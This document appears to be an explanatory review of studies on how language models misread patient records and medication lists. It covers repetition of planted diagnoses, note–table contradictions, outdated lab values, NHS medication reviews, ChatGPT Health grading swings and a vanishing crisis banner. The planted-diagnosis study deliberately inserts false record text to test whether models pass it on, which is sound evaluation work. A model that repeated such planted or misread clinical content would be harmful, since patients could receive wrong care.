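The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most planted diagnoses. This is consistent with their ratings, because a model that reads a false record carefully will repeat what is in it. The instructions told the models to keep any uncertainty expressed in the notes, and they almost always described the planted diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. These were record errors, in the sense used earlier, that one model created and another passed on.

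The rates also depend on the wording of the diagnosis. When Nemotron wrote the additions instead of Qwen, the main reader repeated only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Nemotron's additions were much shorter, and additions of similar length had similar effects regardless of which model wrote them.

The usual quality scores didn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues made 70 comparisons of overall quality, and only two showed a measurable difference, both tiny. One extra phrase hardly changes the score for a whole summary, even if that phrase is "possible pulmonary embolism".

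A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses against the full records without knowing how the model judge had labelled them. Only 14 were true overcalls. Most of the other ten were reasonable possibilities given the record, so a summary that mentioned them wasn't necessarily wrong. One likely reason is that the team had searched each record for the diagnosis's official billing name and a list of synonyms, which could miss a condition that doctors had worded differently. The 24.6% and 16.1% are therefore rates for repeating planted text, and the rates for repeating false diagnoses are unknown.

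Seven of the 14 true overcalls reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The team chose half the sample from diagnoses that the judge had marked as repeated, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often overcalls reappear in general.

### When notes and tables disagree

Repetition alone did little harm in either study. But the dobutamine sentence is dangerous because a later result contradicts it, and neither Cahoon and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested copied statements of that kind. Research on contradictions between notes and structured data comes closer to testing this.

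In *EHRCon* (2024), Kwon, Kim and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare 105 notes from MIMIC-III with the tables of the same patients' data. Of the 4,101 items they checked, such as a white cell count or the start of an antibiotic, 1,168 (28%) didn't match.

| Type of note | Items checked | Items that didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 1,908 | 727 (38%) |
| Physician's note | 1,530 | 300 (20%) |
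| Nursing note | 663 | 141 (21%) |

The team suggests that discharge summaries did worst because doctors write them at the end of a stay, not as events happen. The 28% includes every item with even one differing detail, so it is not a rate of false statements. Time accounted for 56% of the mismatches, and 58% of those, or about a third of all mismatches, were differences of exactly one hour, which may come from the hospital's software. Removing patients' identities from the data may have created other mismatches.

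The annotators also didn't assume the tables were right. A missing table entry may mean the note is wrong or that nobody entered the data. Kwon and her co-workers name copying as one cause of disagreement, but they didn't trace which mismatches came from copied text.

The same group's later work, *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers statements that no single table entry can confirm, such as how a patient's condition changed over time. Annotators found that 2,195 of 8,042 items (27%) were inconsistent with the tables. The team also built a system that gives a model several tools for searching the tables. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it classified 73% to 80% of the items correctly, depending on the type of note, under a lenient standard that accepts any clinically plausible reading. The group's earlier system classified 28% to 49% correctly with the same model.

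Good scores can hide missed contradictions, as with the model judge that overlooked wrongly dated medicines. In physicians' notes, a program that found every item and marked them all as matching would score about 84%, while Gemini scored 80%. Gemini clearly beat that approach only in discharge summaries, where 58% of the items matched and it scored 77%.

The most common mistake for every model tested was reaching a conclusion before searching far enough. In the dobutamine example, a model that found the day 1 order to stop the drug and looked no further would confirm the false sentence from day 6.

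### Old results returned as new

Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedCache*, tested whether models confuse old and current facts, using 188 multiple-choice questions they wrote about 91 MIMIC-IV patients, each with at least eight hospital admissions. One question asked for a patient's latest partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8, an earlier result from the same admission. Doctors use this test to adjust doses of the blood thinner heparin. For a patient on heparin, 102.8 would usually be a reason to lower the dose and 38.6 a reason to raise it.

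The underlying model, Qwen 3.6 35B, answered 70.5% of the questions correctly when it received the long record without a memory system (a program that selects or condenses the record for a model). Outdated evidence accounted for 55% of its errors, or about one question in six if each wrong answer had one cause. Outdated evidence was also the largest error category for six of the seven memory systems.

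In another test, Chan and colleagues added old laboratory values and facts from unrelated specialties to the records. Accuracy with the full record fell from 0.417 to 0.333. Every score in this test matches a whole number of questions out of 24, so the fall may amount to only two questions. The team added both kinds of distraction together, so the old values may not have caused the fall.

An outdated laboratory value is easier to handle than a copied sentence. The value keeps its original date, so a program can sort the results and take the latest. A copied sentence has the date of the newer note, so sorting by date would put the false sentence about dobutamine after the restart. A program would first have to trace the sentence back to the note where it first appeared.

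### Deciding what has been replaced

Even correct dates are not enough to determine which facts still apply. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, give the example of an increased insulin dose. A program that searches by similarity of meaning may return both the old and new doses, because both closely match a question about insulin. Deleting the old dose would prevent this confusion but destroy the treatment history. It would also be wrong to always treat a new drug as a replacement for an older one, because doctors often add a drug to the ones a patient already takes.

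The STAM system keeps current facts in one store and replaced facts in another. When a new entry arrives, a model identifies which earlier facts the entry affects. But on one set of synthetic patient histories, STAM found only 54% of the pairs in which a newer fact had replaced an older one.

GPT-5 also made mistakes without such help. Given as much of the record as would fit, it correctly answered 66% of the questions about updated facts and 62% of those about a patient's current state. STAM raised these scores only to 68% and 66%. On three of the four benchmarks, GPT-5 did better overall with the full record than with STAM's selection.

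The 62% is hard to interpret because those questions come from *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), where an audit found faults in 56% of the automatically generated reference answers it checked. The benchmark does contain a clear example of the problem, however. A patient's gallstones had resolved, but a search of the record returned them labelled "present", and the model answered incorrectly. A search that took account of time corrected the answer.

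A model may find the newer fact and still not use it. *STALE* (2026) tested general-purpose assistants, not clinical systems, on 400 situations in which new information made an old memory invalid. Models that recognised a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information, and they were especially likely to fail when the question assumed the old fact was still true. A doctor who had read the copied sentence might ask such a question on day 6, "Now that she is off dobutamine, can she leave intensive care?" A good answer would first have to correct the doctor's belief that she is off the drug.

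## Medication reviews on real patient records

A medication list looks easier to read than a hospital note, because each line names one drug and gives its status. But the lines do not all mean the same thing. One may record what a doctor prescribed, another what a pharmacy handed over, and a third what the patient reported taking. This invented list belongs to a man with high blood pressure:

| Medicine | Instruction | Origin of the entry | Status |
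|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine 5 mg tablet | Take two once daily | Doctor's prescription | Active |
| Atorvastatin 20 mg tablet | Take one daily | Doctor's prescription | Active |
| Ibuprofen 400 mg tablet | Take one up to three times daily as needed | Pharmacy's dispensing record | Active |
| Brufen 400 mg tablet | Take one up to three times daily as needed | Patient's report | Active |

Like the simvastatin entry described earlier, the amlodipine line splits the dose between two fields:

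```
5 mg per tablet × 2 tablets × once a day = 10 mg a day
```

A model that reads only the first field will report 5 mg. If the man's blood pressure is still too high and his doctor asks what to change, the model might suggest raising the dose to 10 mg, which would be sensible for a patient on 5 mg. But he already takes 10 mg, the usual maximum, so he probably needs another drug. If the doctor followed the advice by doubling the number of tablets, the patient would take 20 mg.

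Brufen is a brand of ibuprofen, so the last two lines name the same drug. A model that doesn't link the brand to ibuprofen will miss the duplication, and one that adds the two lines together will get 2,400 mg a day. The man may be taking half that amount or none, because "as needed" sets only an upper limit, and the list doesn't show whether he has one box of tablets or two.

A patient whose record lists atorvastatin may have stopped taking it months ago. In *Using a Living Lab to Refine an Electronic Prescribing Workflow*, a German pharmacist complained that discontinued medicines still appear on patients' medication plans, and a doctor wanted to be allowed to remove prescriptions that patients don't take. Clinic notes often contain the missing information. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) points out that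 outpatient notes record starts, stops, pauses and dose changes that the structured list may lack. But notes have problems too, including medication lists copied from older notes.

Medication lists for the same patient often differ. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* compared the lists of 751 older Dutch patients with those of their doctors and pharmacists. For 72% of the patients, the three lists differed in the name, dose or frequency of at least one medicine. These differences affected only 22% of the medicines, but patients took eight on average, so most had at least one mismatch.

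### 277 patients in north-west England

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on real medication lists. The study used the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, a region of the NHS, Britain's public health service. The task was a medication review, in which a clinician checks whether a patient's medicines are still safe and suitable.

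The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and anyone can run on their own computers. It received each patient's coded history in date order, with diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. It received no clinic notes, although some prescriptions carried a short remark, and it could not look anything up. It had to list the problems that needed action and propose what to do.

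The team first looked in the records for a way to grade the model's answers. Some past reviews had a code for recommending that a drug be stopped, and others had a code for recommending that it be continued. Medicines changed within three months at almost the same rate after both (30.8% and 30.2%), so the codes could not be used for grading. An experienced clinician who had not helped build the system judged the answers instead.

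The sample consisted of three groups of 100 patients. Those in the first group had a known warning sign of unsafe prescribing, such as a beta-blocker prescribed to someone with asthma. Those in the second had no such sign but resembled the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent medical contacts. For the third, the team chose 50 patients the model had flagged and 50 it had cleared from the wider population without warning signs. The team then excluded 23 patients, mainly because of faulty data, which left 277.

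| Clinician's verdict | Patients | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one problem that needed action | 206 | The model flagged all 206. It identified every problem correctly in 121, and in 71 of those it also proposed the right action. |
| No problem that needed action | 71 | The model cleared 59 and wrongly flagged 12. |

The whole answer was therefore right for 130 of the 277 patients, or 47%. Of these 130 patients, 59 needed no action. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, the whole answer was right for 71, or about a third.

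A partly wrong answer could still be useful. For each of the 206 patients, at least one of the problems the model flagged was real. In 57 cases it flagged both real and false problems, and in 28 it flagged only real problems but missed others. The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if somebody had followed the advice without checking it. One failure could have caused severe harm. The model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, which is risky in heart failure, but did not account for the possibility that the patient needed it to control her heart rate.

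The model did worse for patients with more medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with fifteen or more. The patients with more medicines were also older and had more illnesses, and the researchers could not separate the three effects, so longer lists may not be the cause.

### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

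| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting when more information was needed | 51 | The model advised withholding methotrexate, a specialist's drug for rheumatic disease, without consulting the specialist. |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | It advised restarting four kinds of heart medicine for a very frail 80-year-old woman. |
| Misunderstanding how British care works | 30 | It treated two strengths of the same tablet as an accidental duplicate. |
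| Factual error | 25 | It took Monomil XL, a nitrate for the heart, for an opioid. |
| Right aim, unsafe route | 23 | It advised stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually. |

The researchers conclude that failures of reasoning about context outnumber factual errors by six to one, and that giving models more medical knowledge will therefore not solve the main problem. The ratio depends on how they classify the 30 failures about British care. They count these as failures of context, but they also describe them as a gap in the model's basic knowledge of British prescribing customs. If they counted them as missing knowledge, the ratio would be a little over two to one.

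The instructions to the model probably caused some of the failures in the first row. The model had to recommend a specific action, such as "Stop diltiazem", and could recommend referral to a specialist only if it also stated what needed to happen. In the methotrexate case, the best answer was to ask the specialist. The researchers acknowledge that requiring decisive action may have contributed to the model's overconfidence.

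### Misread lists and poor judgement

The five causes don't distinguish misreading a patient's record from reading it correctly but giving bad advice. The published examples make the difference clearer.

| In the record | Model's conclusion | Clinician's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine, 225 mg once daily and 150 mg twice daily | The patient takes 525 mg a day. | The first prescription had replaced the second. |
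| Ramipril and quinapril, both active | The patient takes two drugs of the same class. | Ramipril was a substitute while quinapril was out of stock. |
| Ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets | One prescription is a mistake. | The patient needs both to reach 3.75 mg. |
| Type 1 diabetes, no insulin listed | The patient urgently needs to start insulin. | A hospital team supplies her insulin. |
| Citalopram 20 mg tablets, one and a half daily | The dose of 30 mg is above the limit of 20 mg. | The limit for this patient is 40 mg. |
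| Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, creatinine 135 µmol/L | The dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. | A lower dose also requires old age or low body weight. |

The first two are misreadings. The record noted that the patient was not taking both venlafaxine prescriptions at the same time, and a remark explained the shortage of quinapril. These are model errors in the terms used earlier, because the record contained enough for a correct answer. The venlafaxine error could have done real harm, because the patient was pregnant and the model advised stopping both prescriptions, which would have left her without the antidepressant.

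The model read the two ramipril strengths correctly but misjudged why both were prescribed. Its instructions explained that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose, but it still made mistakes about duplicates in what appear to be 19 patients. In another of these cases, it correctly added 2 mg and 4 mg perindopril tablets to get 6 mg, then recommended replacing them with a 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist.

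The insulin case shows the danger of a model treating a medication list as complete. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin. This woman had a glucose sensor and moderately raised blood sugar, so she must have been getting insulin somewhere. A doctor who prescribed it again could have doubled her supply. The safe response to the missing entry was to ask who was treating her diabetes.

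The model handled the record correctly in the citalopram and apixaban cases but misapplied the dosing rules. For citalopram, it correctly multiplied the tablet strength by the number of tablets to get 30 mg, then applied the wrong limit. For apixaban, it read the dose and creatinine correctly but applied only part of the rule for reducing the dose.

Normand and colleagues classify some misreadings of the record as factual errors. The model took Monomil XL for clopidogrel in one patient and for a calcium channel blocker in another, and both times it warned of a duplicate treatment that didn't exist. Other misreadings are among the 51 failures to seek more information. For a 32-year-old woman whose record mentioned a pregnancy five months earlier, the model advised stopping the contraceptive pill immediately, although she might no longer have been pregnant. The researchers didn't count misreadings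 separately, so the 30 failures about British care, 17% of the total, give only a rough idea of their share, which could be higher.

Models also often show poor judgement on narrower tasks. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* asked GPT-4o which medicines doctors should consider stopping for older emergency patients. The model was good at recognising medicines that met none of the standard criteria for stopping (precision 0.83, recall 0.90). When it had to apply the relevant criteria and make a recommendation, precision fell to 0.47 and recall to 0.76. It recommended stopping 11.6% of the medicines, compared with 1.9% for medical students.

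Several recent warnings about models and medicines concern knowledge of drugs, which is a separate skill from reading a list. A model could know every correct dose and still wrongly report that the man in the invented example takes 5 mg of amlodipine. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, recommended a dangerously high dose. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models made dosing errors. The test came from Doximity, whose own dose-checking tool did better.

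### A judge who had seen the answers

The clinician in the NHS study read the model's answer while reviewing each patient, so the perfect detection rate, 206 out of 206, is weaker evidence than it looks. The rate means that the clinician never found a problem in a patient the model had cleared, and a reviewer who has just read that a patient is fine may search less carefully.

Normand and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by running the model ten times on each patient. When it had flagged a patient at first, it did so again 96.4% of the time. When it had cleared a patient, it did so again only 62.9% of the time. They used these rates to estimate how often a new run would agree with the clinician about whether a patient had a problem:

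```
new run:       (206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277  ≈  88%
original run:  (206 + 59) / 277                  ≈  96%
```

The clinician agreed with the run shown on the screen about eight percentage points more often than with other runs of the same model. An independent judge should agree with every run about equally often, so the gap suggests that seeing that run influenced the verdicts. The researchers treat the gap as the minimum size of that influence.

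The clinician may also have accepted some doubtful problems after reading the model's reasoning, which would inflate the count. The team estimated from the third group of patients that about 42% of people without a warning sign had a prescribing problem that needed action, which is a high rate for such a group. No clinician reviewed the patients without seeing the model's answers, so the study can't show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

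The finding that the model often gives a wrong or incomplete answer is more reliable, because a tendency to agree with the model would hide errors, not create them. But it applies to a model that is now more than a year old. The team could use only models that ran inside a secure computing environment, which excluded the largest ones. On an automated score from 0 to 1, gpt-oss-120b got 0.46, and the three other models they tried did worse. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 0.33, and Google's MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B got 0.24 and 0.20. gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one.

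### Getting the list right first

A medication review assumes that the medication list is correct, which medication reconciliation is meant to ensure. Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, divide reconciliation into three tasks: establishing what the patient really takes, finding where the lists differ, and deciding what to do about each difference. They found 94 studies that used AI for at least one of these tasks. All of them dealt with the first, mostly by extracting drug names from notes or identifying pills in photographs. Two also looked for differences between lists, and none tried to resolve them. The search ended in June 2024, so it missed most work with recent language models.

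Later studies still concentrate on the first task. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* describes AMREC, which goes further than most. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training extracts 18 details from each prescription, and a voice program then goes through the list with the patient, corrects discrepancies and asks about other medicines. The extraction was 98.3% accurate, which would leave two or three errors among the 144 details in a list of eight medicines. An error in the number of tablets would be far more serious than one in tablet colour.

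The most detailed recent test is Pator's, described earlier. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, found nearly all the active medicines, even for patients who had sixteen of them. The smaller models missed common drugs as well as obscure ones. For example, when given FHIR code, Mistral-7B missed hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure tablet, in 34 of the 53 patients who had an active prescription for it.

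The medication names the models had to give included the tablet strength but not the dosing instruction. For the man in the invented example, "Amlodipine 5 mg tablet" would count as correct, and a model that treated the dose as one tablet a day would lose no points. The test also could not detect when a patient had stopped taking a drug whose prescription was still active.

Real documents don't always label a drug's status clearly. In *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o*, the model extracted current medicines from medical reports with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.98. In two cases, it included a drug that a report had marked "to be stopped". The patient may not have followed that instruction, so the most useful list would have included both the drug and the instruction. Models can also misread timing in hospital summaries. One model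 dated long-standing home medicines to the day of admission.

### How often people get it wrong

Doctors and nurses also make many errors in medication lists. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation* compared the medicines that physicians and pharmacists recorded for the same 65 patients on admission to hospital. The physicians recorded 189 medicines, 43% fewer than the pharmacists' 334. The paper also cites an earlier study of 286 patients, in which physicians recorded 2,548 medicines, 17% fewer than the pharmacists' 3,085.

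In *Impacts of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on discrepancies*, half of a group of elderly Jordanian patients had at least one unintended discrepancy. Omissions were the most common kind, followed by wrong doses. Pharmacy Times' *Medication Reconciliation* (2026) reports medication errors in up to 67% of patients on admission and about 36% at discharge.

The physicians' 189 out of 334 is not directly comparable to the near-perfect recall of Llama 3.3 70B because the tasks were different. The model received a complete history with a status on every line, whereas the physicians had to find out what newly admitted patients were taking, often in a hurry. The pharmacists compiled longer lists partly because reconciliation was their job. A fair comparison would give a model and a clinician the same incomplete sources and check both against what the patient actually takes, though only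 the patient may know that.

There is some evidence that models and clinicians catch more prescription errors when they work together. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* concludes that models still fall short of pharmacists, but it cites a trial by Ong and colleagues in which a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

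## A reporter connects his own health data to ChatGPT

Most of the tests so far used research datasets or invented patients. In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tried ChatGPT Health as an ordinary customer could, connecting his own data and asking about his heart. OpenAI had just opened the product to people on a waiting list. Fowler described the results in a syndicated column, *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

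### A grade between F and B

Fowler started with the Apple Health app, which held ten years of data from his watches, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements.

| What Fowler did | What ChatGPT answered |
|---|---|
| Asked for recommendations and warning signs | His sleep and activity were good, but he should ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in resting heart rate. |
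| Asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity | F |
| Asked whether he really deserved to fail | No. The grade was a rough one from device data alone, and his medical records would make it more useful. |
| Connected his medical records and asked for a grade for the decade | D |
| Repeated the question several times | Grades from F to B |

Fowler's doctor rejected the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's assessment "baseless".

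Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave Fowler a C, and between a C and a B− when he repeated the question. Neither chatbot suggested testing for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that his doctor decided to check. Fowler did find ChatGPT useful for plotting his data and for answering narrower questions, such as how his activity changed after he had children.

OpenAI told Fowler it could not reproduce the swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers naturally vary. Both companies said their products do not provide clinical assessments. Fowler replied that the chatbots could have declined to grade him, as they had declined to say at what age he might die.

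### Four different faults

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of the poor grade on an Apple Watch estimate of his VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring VO2 max takes a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can run low by an average of 13%. With an error of that size, a true value of 40 would appear as about 35. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade.

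A second fault concerns changes of device. In ChatGPT's plot of Fowler's resting heart rate, the line jumped whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the watches measured it differently. If an old watch shows 58 beats per minute and a new one shows 63 for the same heart rate, a model that compares the two readings directly will report a rise that never happened. The "notable increase" in ChatGPT's first answer may have been one of these jumps. Apple Health stores the source of each reading, so a program could check whether a change coincided with a new watch.

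Across conversations, ChatGPT also lost track of Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes did not use his recent blood tests, though it had access to them. Losing his age alone could change the grade, because a VO2 max of 35 is low for a 25-year-old man but good for a 65-year-old man.

The last fault is that the grade was unstable, swinging from F to B. Medicine has no standard A-to-F scale for heart health, so the model had to create one each time, which explains some variation but hardly a swing that large. Doctors normally use a risk calculator, which combines factors such as age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and gives the same result for the same inputs. Claude's grades varied less, but that doesn't show they were more accurate.

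### What one person's test can show

Fowler's data barely changed between questions, so his test shows that the product could give contradictory answers about the same person. This is true regardless of how healthy his heart is. The test can't show how often this happens, because it involved one person with an unusually long history of watch data, and Fowler didn't report how many times he repeated the question. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the swings, but it gave no details of its attempt, so that result doesn't show how common they are either.

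The evidence that the F was wrong is good but incomplete. Fowler had asked about "heart health and longevity", while his doctor addressed his risk of a heart attack. A person can have a low risk of a heart attack and still be unfit. Topol's criticism is more direct, because it concerns the data ChatGPT relied on.

The reporter tested an early version of the product. By July 2026, OpenAI had moved it to newer models, GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users.

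### How the same question can lead to different data

Even at five tokens each, six million heartbeat measurements would take up about 30 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so software has to select or condense them. OpenAI told Fowler only that custom code helps ChatGPT Health organise personal data and put it in context.

A likely explanation for the swings comes from LLMonFHIR, the Stanford app described at the start, whose developers published how it works. Schmiedmayer and colleagues found that when people asked identical questions, the model's tool calls requested different items. When five physicians asked for a summary of the same patient's conditions, each got a different answer.

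Failed tool calls were also the main reason the app's scores for laboratory questions ranged from 0 to 5. When the model received the right values, the physicians generally found its summaries precise, so the problem was more in fetching the data than in reading it.

If ChatGPT Health works in a similar way, each of Fowler's grades could have been a fair reading of different data. These combinations are invented:

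| Data that reach the model | Plausible grade |
|---|---|
| VO2 max estimate and heart-rate variability | F |
| VO2 max estimate, blood pressure and cholesterol | C |
| Blood pressure, cholesterol and weight | B |

This would fit OpenAI's remark about weighing sources differently, but it is only an inference. Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same data can produce different grades. A log of the tool calls would help separate the two explanations. If the model fetched the same items each time and still gave different grades, differences in what it fetched could not be the cause.

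LLMonFHIR's filter would have kept the model from answering Fowler's question, which covered a decade, but its developers planned to let the model include dates in its tool calls so it could fetch older results.

### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

In the same month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product on a larger scale in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a remark such as a friend's reassurance or an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. ChatGPT had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency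 department.

The team typed all the results, with units and reference ranges, into the messages and did not connect any records, so the study tests how ChatGPT Health used results but not whether it could fetch them.

Adding findings usually helped. In scenarios with a single correct answer, accuracy rose from 55% to 78%. It rose most for patients who could safely stay at home, from 5% to 66%.

The best-known result is that ChatGPT recommended waiting for a doctor's appointment in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%). But those answers covered only two scenarios, and 28 of the 33 were about one of them, an asthma attack. In a separate check with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, all 128 answers were correct. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general.

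The other five failures, all from the version with laboratory results, concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In some of these answers, the model called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine reassuring, although his other results showed ketoacidosis and the model had recognised it. It had read the numbers correctly but given the normal ones too much weight.

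### The crisis banner that disappeared

ChatGPT can display a banner with the words "Help is available" and a link to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one scenario, a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind asked for help. The banner appeared with all 16 answers when the message contained no test results, but with none of the 16 when it included normal results.

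The tests were a thyroid test, a blood count and a basic chemistry panel. Doctors may use them to look for a physical cause of depression, but normal results don't make a suicidal person safer. According to one answer to the patient, the results were normal and did not suggest a medical cause for the suicidal thoughts.

The written advice was equally urgent in both versions. All 32 answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the team considered acceptable. But without the banner, the patient lost a direct link to someone they could talk to immediately.

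The team tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts in all. The counts come from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*:

| Scenario | Banner with test results | Banner without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
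| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Total | 18 of 112 | 23 of 112 |

The added findings made the banner disappear in one scenario and appear more often in two others, so information with little bearing on the danger could switch a crisis warning off or on. The results don't show that normal laboratory values generally suppress these warnings. The four scenarios in which the banner never appeared are at least as worrying.

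Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method in mind. The difference is small and depends on a few scenarios: the banner appeared in 25 of 128 answers (20%) when patients had no specific method and 16 of 96 (17%) when they did. The team also describes the banner as "unpredictable", which fits the counts better.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the laboratory values either, because the longer version also included vital signs, examination findings and a sentence saying that the results had just appeared in the patient's online account. One possible explanation is that a separate program checks for signs of a crisis, which are less prominent in a message full of test results. This would not explain why the banner appeared more often after the failed antidepressant treatment.

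The finding matters for connected records because software can give the model results that the user never typed. A person in crisis would have no way of knowing that an old, normal blood count had affected what appeared on the screen.

### OpenAI's reply to the study

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gave a misleading picture of its performance. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI also said it had designed the tool for longer conversations, in which users give more context when asked follow-up questions.

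The study's instructions support this objection. They required the model to recommend a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested the effect of the format by giving six models the 60 original cases in four ways. Rewriting the cases as ordinary patient messages and allowing a free answer slightly lowered performance. The models did better when they received the ordinary messages but still had to choose a category. The forced choice therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures by itself, although the wording of the cases did matter.

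The objection is weaker for the crisis banner. Both versions required the same form of answer, so the format cannot explain why the banner appeared in only one of them. A longer conversation might have triggered the banner later, but a person in crisis may send only one message.

Newer models may handle breathing emergencies better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases (8%), compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These cases differ from the asthma scenario, so ChatGPT-5.5's rate is not directly comparable with the earlier failure rate.

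### Products available in December 2026

Patients and clinicians now have several products that can read personal health data. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the wider American release in July. Austria's *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI announced an expansion to Android, desktop computers and its personal AI agents. For clinicians, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link to Epic's hospital software in September. Seugling's *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence offers any American practice a free version connected to patients' charts.

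| Product | Intended users | Data it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | American adults | Apple Health, supported hospital records, One Medical and Function Health |
| Claude | People with paid accounts | Apple Health and Android Health Connect |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and their clinicians | Epic records |
| OpenEvidence | American medical practices | Patients' charts |

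Health in ChatGPT can now also send unprompted suggestions and reminders. Austria warns that these can sound complete even when the underlying records are incomplete. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after a patient stops taking it, and advises users to check important details against the original source. During setup, users can remove old conditions and medicines and add missing ones, which makes them responsible for part of medication reconciliation.

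Clinicians who use the Epic link have a similar responsibility. The link can read a record but cannot change it or place orders, and OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* states that clinicians must still review the record themselves.

### "Safe" answers and correct ones

OpenAI reports that physicians who tested ChatGPT with connected health records gave 4,363 ratings across 27 kinds of task and rated 99.1% of responses safe. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that reviews of medication history and safety scored lowest, at 97.9% across 284 tasks, which would mean about six unsafe responses.

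A safe answer can still misstate the record. A safety rating would have missed most of the model's mistakes in the medication reviews from north-west England, because few would have caused serious harm. OpenAI also doesn't state in its announcement whether the records belonged to real patients. It reports that more than 93% of responses were rated "good" or better for accuracy, but those responses were to questions about public databases, such as those of drug labels and clinical trials.

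OpenAI states that physicians tested the patient version extensively with connected health data before release, but it gives no error rate. As of early December 2026, no maker of these products appears to have published an error rate measured on real patients' records.

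## Whether users notice errors about their own records

OpenAI's advice to check important details against the original source helps only if users notice when an answer about them looks wrong.

### Why these errors may be hard to notice

Suppose a model overlooks the units and tells the invented patient that her glucose has fallen from 104 to 6.9 since last year. If she opens her record to check, she will find both numbers and may trust the answer more.

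A patient can't check a chatbot's reading of her glucose on a website, as she could a claim about metformin's side effects. She could check the answer against her record, but she asked the model because she found the record hard to read. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

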